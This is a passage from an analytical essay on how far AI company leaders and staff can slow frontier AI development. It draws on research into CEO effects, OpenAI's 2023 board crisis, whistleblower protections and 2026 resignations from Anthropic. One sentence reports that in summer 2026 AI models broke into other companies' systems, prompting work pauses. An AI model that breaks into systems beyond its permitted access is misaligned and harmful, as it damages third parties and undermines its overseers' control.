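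| Share of variance | 1950–69 | 1970–89 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Firm | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The chief executive's share of the variance in profits quadrupled, while the industry's share fell by 90%. Shares of variance also make effects look smaller than they are, because variance uses squared distances. If chief executives account for 16% of the variance, the typical difference in profits due to them is about 40% as large as the typical difference overall, since 0.4 squared is 0.16.

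Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of the measured effect of chief executives was luck. If leaders had no influence and each year's profit depended on a roll of the dice, one leader's average over five years would still differ from the previous leader's, and the method would count that difference as the leader's effect. When Fitza replaced real profits with random numbers, the method still attributed 13.3% of the variance to chief executives, compared with 17.7% for the real data. He concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% of the variance was clearly distinguishable from chance.

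Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replied that this overstated the role of luck. Their sample had 20,348 yearly results and 2,228 more chief executives than firms. The second number is 11% of the first, and 11% is also the effect they found in random numbers. Random numbers are all luck, but luck explains only part of real profits, so it should inflate the real figure by less. A standard statistical correction lowered their estimate from 18% to 13% for the real data and from 11% to zero for the random data. A different method, designed for data in which leaders are grouped within firms, gave about 22%. Fitza (2016), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, maintained that the effect was mostly chance.

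*Managing with Style* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, examined decisions as well as profits, following about 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms. If a firm borrows more after a manager arrives, and the manager's next firm does too, the manager probably favors borrowing. The study found personal patterns like this in investment, borrowing, acquisitions and research spending. But boards may have hired these managers because they already wanted those policies. *Managers with and without Style* (2013), by Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce, found that policies changed no more than usual after a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the firm's performance or plans, such as death.

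A chief executive is also only one of several top managers. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017 and found that the other managers' effects were important but smaller.

These results count against the strongest structural view, in which it makes no difference who leads. But a leader's effect on profits doesn't measure their freedom to slow down. If Amodei delays a model by six weeks and the company loses nothing, the delay doesn't add to the measured chief-executive effect, although it may have made the world safer. A chief executive who is good at sales could raise profits for years without being free to delay anything. And if all five leading companies raced, a study of their speed would find hardly any difference between their leaders, even if each had been free to stop. The research on managers' habits is more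 relevant, but it covers ordinary decisions, such as how much to borrow, which rarely set a leader against the whole company.

### Five days in November 2023

The best-known attempt to change an AI company from the top began with OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had six members at the time: Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

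1. **Friday 17 November:** Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but heard the news only minutes before the public did. Pachocki and two other senior researchers resigned that night.
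2. **The weekend:** Investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors reportedly asked Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.
3. **Monday 20 November:** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed the letter too, and said that he regretted his part in the dismissal.
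4. **Tuesday 21 November:** The two sides reached a deal. Altman came back as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

Supporters of the structural view can point out that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but could not make the decision last. OpenAI needed its researchers and Microsoft's computing power, and was about to lose both. Pfeffer and Salancik would predict this, since they thought that outsiders gain power over an organisation by supplying what it needs. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

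Supporters of the agency view can reply that four directors removed the head of the world's best-known AI company in an afternoon, and that other people's choices then reversed the decision. If Nadella had not offered jobs to the employees who backed Altman, their threat to leave would have been much weaker. The directors also made avoidable mistakes. They gave staff almost no explanation and had not found a successor the staff would accept.

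Neither side can use Sam Altman's dismissal as evidence of whether a board could slow a company down, because OpenAI's directors were not trying to do that. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that its members learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. A board so poorly informed could not have controlled the pace of development, whatever its legal powers.

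The crisis did show that nearly all of a company's employees, acting together, could overrule its board within five days. They used that power to bring back a chief executive, but employees could in principle use it to demand a slowdown.

### Leaving, speaking up and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers and members of organizations can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work.

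Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways served customers badly even though lorries were taking their business. He suggested that competition had made the service worse, because the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries and stopped complaining, while the government covered the railway's losses. The same may happen at an AI company when its most worried researchers resign, if the company can easily raise money and the people who stay object less.

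In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike continued his safety research at Anthropic, but he could no longer argue for safety inside OpenAI.

Hirschman also noticed that people cannot escape some harms by leaving. Someone who stops buying bad bread doesn't have to eat it, but an engineer who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds. The engineer may stay to prevent something worse, and may find it harder to leave as the danger grows. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes friends at AI companies in this position. They believe that less conscientious people will replace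 them if they quit, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay.

Employees who stay at a company can delay a launch by raising safety concerns. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, he ordered more tests and postponed the launch, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

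It was easier for Amodei to agree because the delay was short and Anthropic already had a written policy that set safety levels for its models and listed what the company should do if a model reached a higher one. The safety team could therefore ask him to apply an existing rule. An employee who thinks the whole company should go more slowly usually has no such rule to cite.

### What engineers feel able to do

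Most research on dissent among technology workers concerns ordinary software companies. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people about ethical concerns they had had at work. These ranged from bugs to whether their industry should exist. Respondents often knew what was wrong but lacked the power to fix it. Some could not afford to lose their jobs, and many worked for organisations that rewarded things other than fixing ethical problems. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need ways to build collective power as well as training to notice ethical problems.

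Some companies give the task to specialists. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed several of these specialists in Silicon Valley, whom they called "ethics owners". The ethics owners had to work within their companies' existing assumptions: that talented engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves, that technical problems are solved with more technology, and that a company can only do what the market will bear. Under these assumptions, an ethics owner can persuade the company to adopt a new checklist, but will find it very hard to argue against building the product.

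Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people with similar jobs for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and could seldom express their results in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Because the companies gave them little formal support, they took a personal risk by raising problems, and people from marginalised groups took the largest risk. Timnit Gebru's case shows how large the risk can be. She jointly led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left after a disagreement with her managers about a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her.

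Researchers at frontier companies are in a stronger position than most of the people in these studies because they are much harder to replace and their employers say publicly that safety is central to their work. But these companies are at least as devoted to launching products. A safety researcher who wants a slower pace has the same difficulty as an ethics owner, because the benefit of preventing a disaster never appears in the results.

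### Secrecy and the right to warn

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the policy within days and later released most former employees from their promises.

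On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had earned
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
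- to support open criticism
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

California has since turned part of this into law. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on severe risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and the largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report it internally.

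Kokotajlo's refusal and the publicity that followed are one of the clearest cases of individuals changing an AI company's behaviour. They led OpenAI to change a rule, which made later criticism safer for others. But OpenAI gave up little by dropping the rule, and defending it would have been embarrassing. The protections are also suited to people who have a specific danger to report. Someone who thinks the company is moving too fast may have nothing hidden to disclose, because the company is open about how fast it is moving.

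### The departures of 2026

Several researchers who were alarmed about AI left Anthropic in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, wrote that the world was in peril and left to write and study poetry, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). His departure led to no visible change. Joe Benton left the safety team at the end of August, and Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September.

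Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. That makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company for money. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to win would make it do so later. His testimony is therefore better evidence about the race than about misconduct at the company.

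Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, supported him. Marks wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Senator Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. He had already called for regulation, so Coxon prompted the promise more than he changed Sanders's view.

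The effect on Anthropic is harder to trace. Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement and one day after Benton called for independent checks on AI companies. Sharma, the Business Standard journalist, described Coxon's exit as the latest trigger for the debate. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some of their work in the summer, after their models broke into other companies' systems, so Amodei would have had good reasons to write the essay even if nobody had resigned.

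Coxon also wanted companies to consider temporarily pausing improvements to their models, and Anthropic later postponed pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's prospectus disclosed the delay, of more than a month, on 26 October, weeks before Amodei announced it. The decision therefore came within about seven weeks of Coxon's resignation. The reason given in the prospectus was to protect the model from theft, which was not Coxon's main concern. The timing is consistent with some influence from him, but no public evidence establishes it.

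Benton left to join METR, which evaluates AI companies, because he thought that the public would not demand restraint while it could not see what was happening inside them. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and that in November METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic might have allowed this even if Benton had stayed. But someone who moves from a company to its evaluator keeps using what he knows, rather than being limited to the one announcement that people who leave the industry can usually make.

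### What gives staff leverage

An engineer's strongest source of leverage is a skill the company cannot easily replace. Rivals compete for the same few researchers, so a company that ignores their views may lose them to a competitor. This favours restraint only if the researchers want restraint and have somewhere better to go. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A researcher who thinks every frontier company is moving too fast cannot make their employer slow down by joining a competitor.

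One resignation hardly changes how much work a company does, but publicizing it may worry customers, recruits and politicians. Publicity worked for Kokotajlo because he had a specific and embarrassing rule to expose. Public warnings may get less attention as they become more common.

Acting together is the most powerful option and the hardest to arrange. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would refuse to work on a dangerous training run if at least 200 of them did so together, but none would refuse alone. If each waits for the others, nobody refuses, as in the assurance game between companies. A trusted outsider could solve this problem by collecting signatures in secret and publishing them only once 200 people had signed. The employees who signed the pacing letter in July 2026 were numerous enough to make such a threat, but they asked for government help instead.

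### What weakens it

Shares discourage people from speaking up as well as from leaving. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares outright and will receive another $3 million over the next three years. If she leaves now, she loses the $3 million. If she stays and wins a slowdown that lowers the share price by a fifth, she loses $1.6 million, even if nobody punishes her. Employees who pledge shares to charity have less to gain personally from a high share price, but they still have a reason to want one, because the charities would receive more. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, apparently an Anthropic employee, had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity.

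Companies also attract and keep people who accept their strategy. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how this works at Anthropic, where Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team until about August. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic selects people who sincerely want to do good. If they believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to build AI well, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and Zarkesh found that the bar for any decision that might make it fall behind was very high. They also have a reason to think badly of competitors, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it.

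Zarkesh reports recognising the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. If that is typical, honest and clever staff could still misjudge their own company, because nearly everyone they work with shares their assumptions. Resignation letters do not show what most employees think, because people who still agree with the strategy tend to stay. Marks's statement suggests that many who stay also want a slower pace. Coxon thought that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. People who believe this can want a general slowdown but oppose one at their own company.

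AI may eventually remove the staff's main source of power, which is the company's need for their work. Infobae reports that in March 2025 Amodei told employees that AI might soon do most technical work, such as writing code, and that Anthropic might hire more slowly to avoid layoffs later. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers stop work, the company loses about 30% of its progress when people do all the research, but about 3% when AI does 90% of it without help.

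Before AI agents can do research without people, there may be a period when each researcher has more power than before. If agents do most of the work but cannot choose problems or check results by themselves, a researcher who stops work also idles the agents she directs. The same walkout would still reduce the company's progress by about 30%, but the company would lose more because its progress would be much faster. Researchers who hope to use this power to slow development would have to act before the agents can manage without them.
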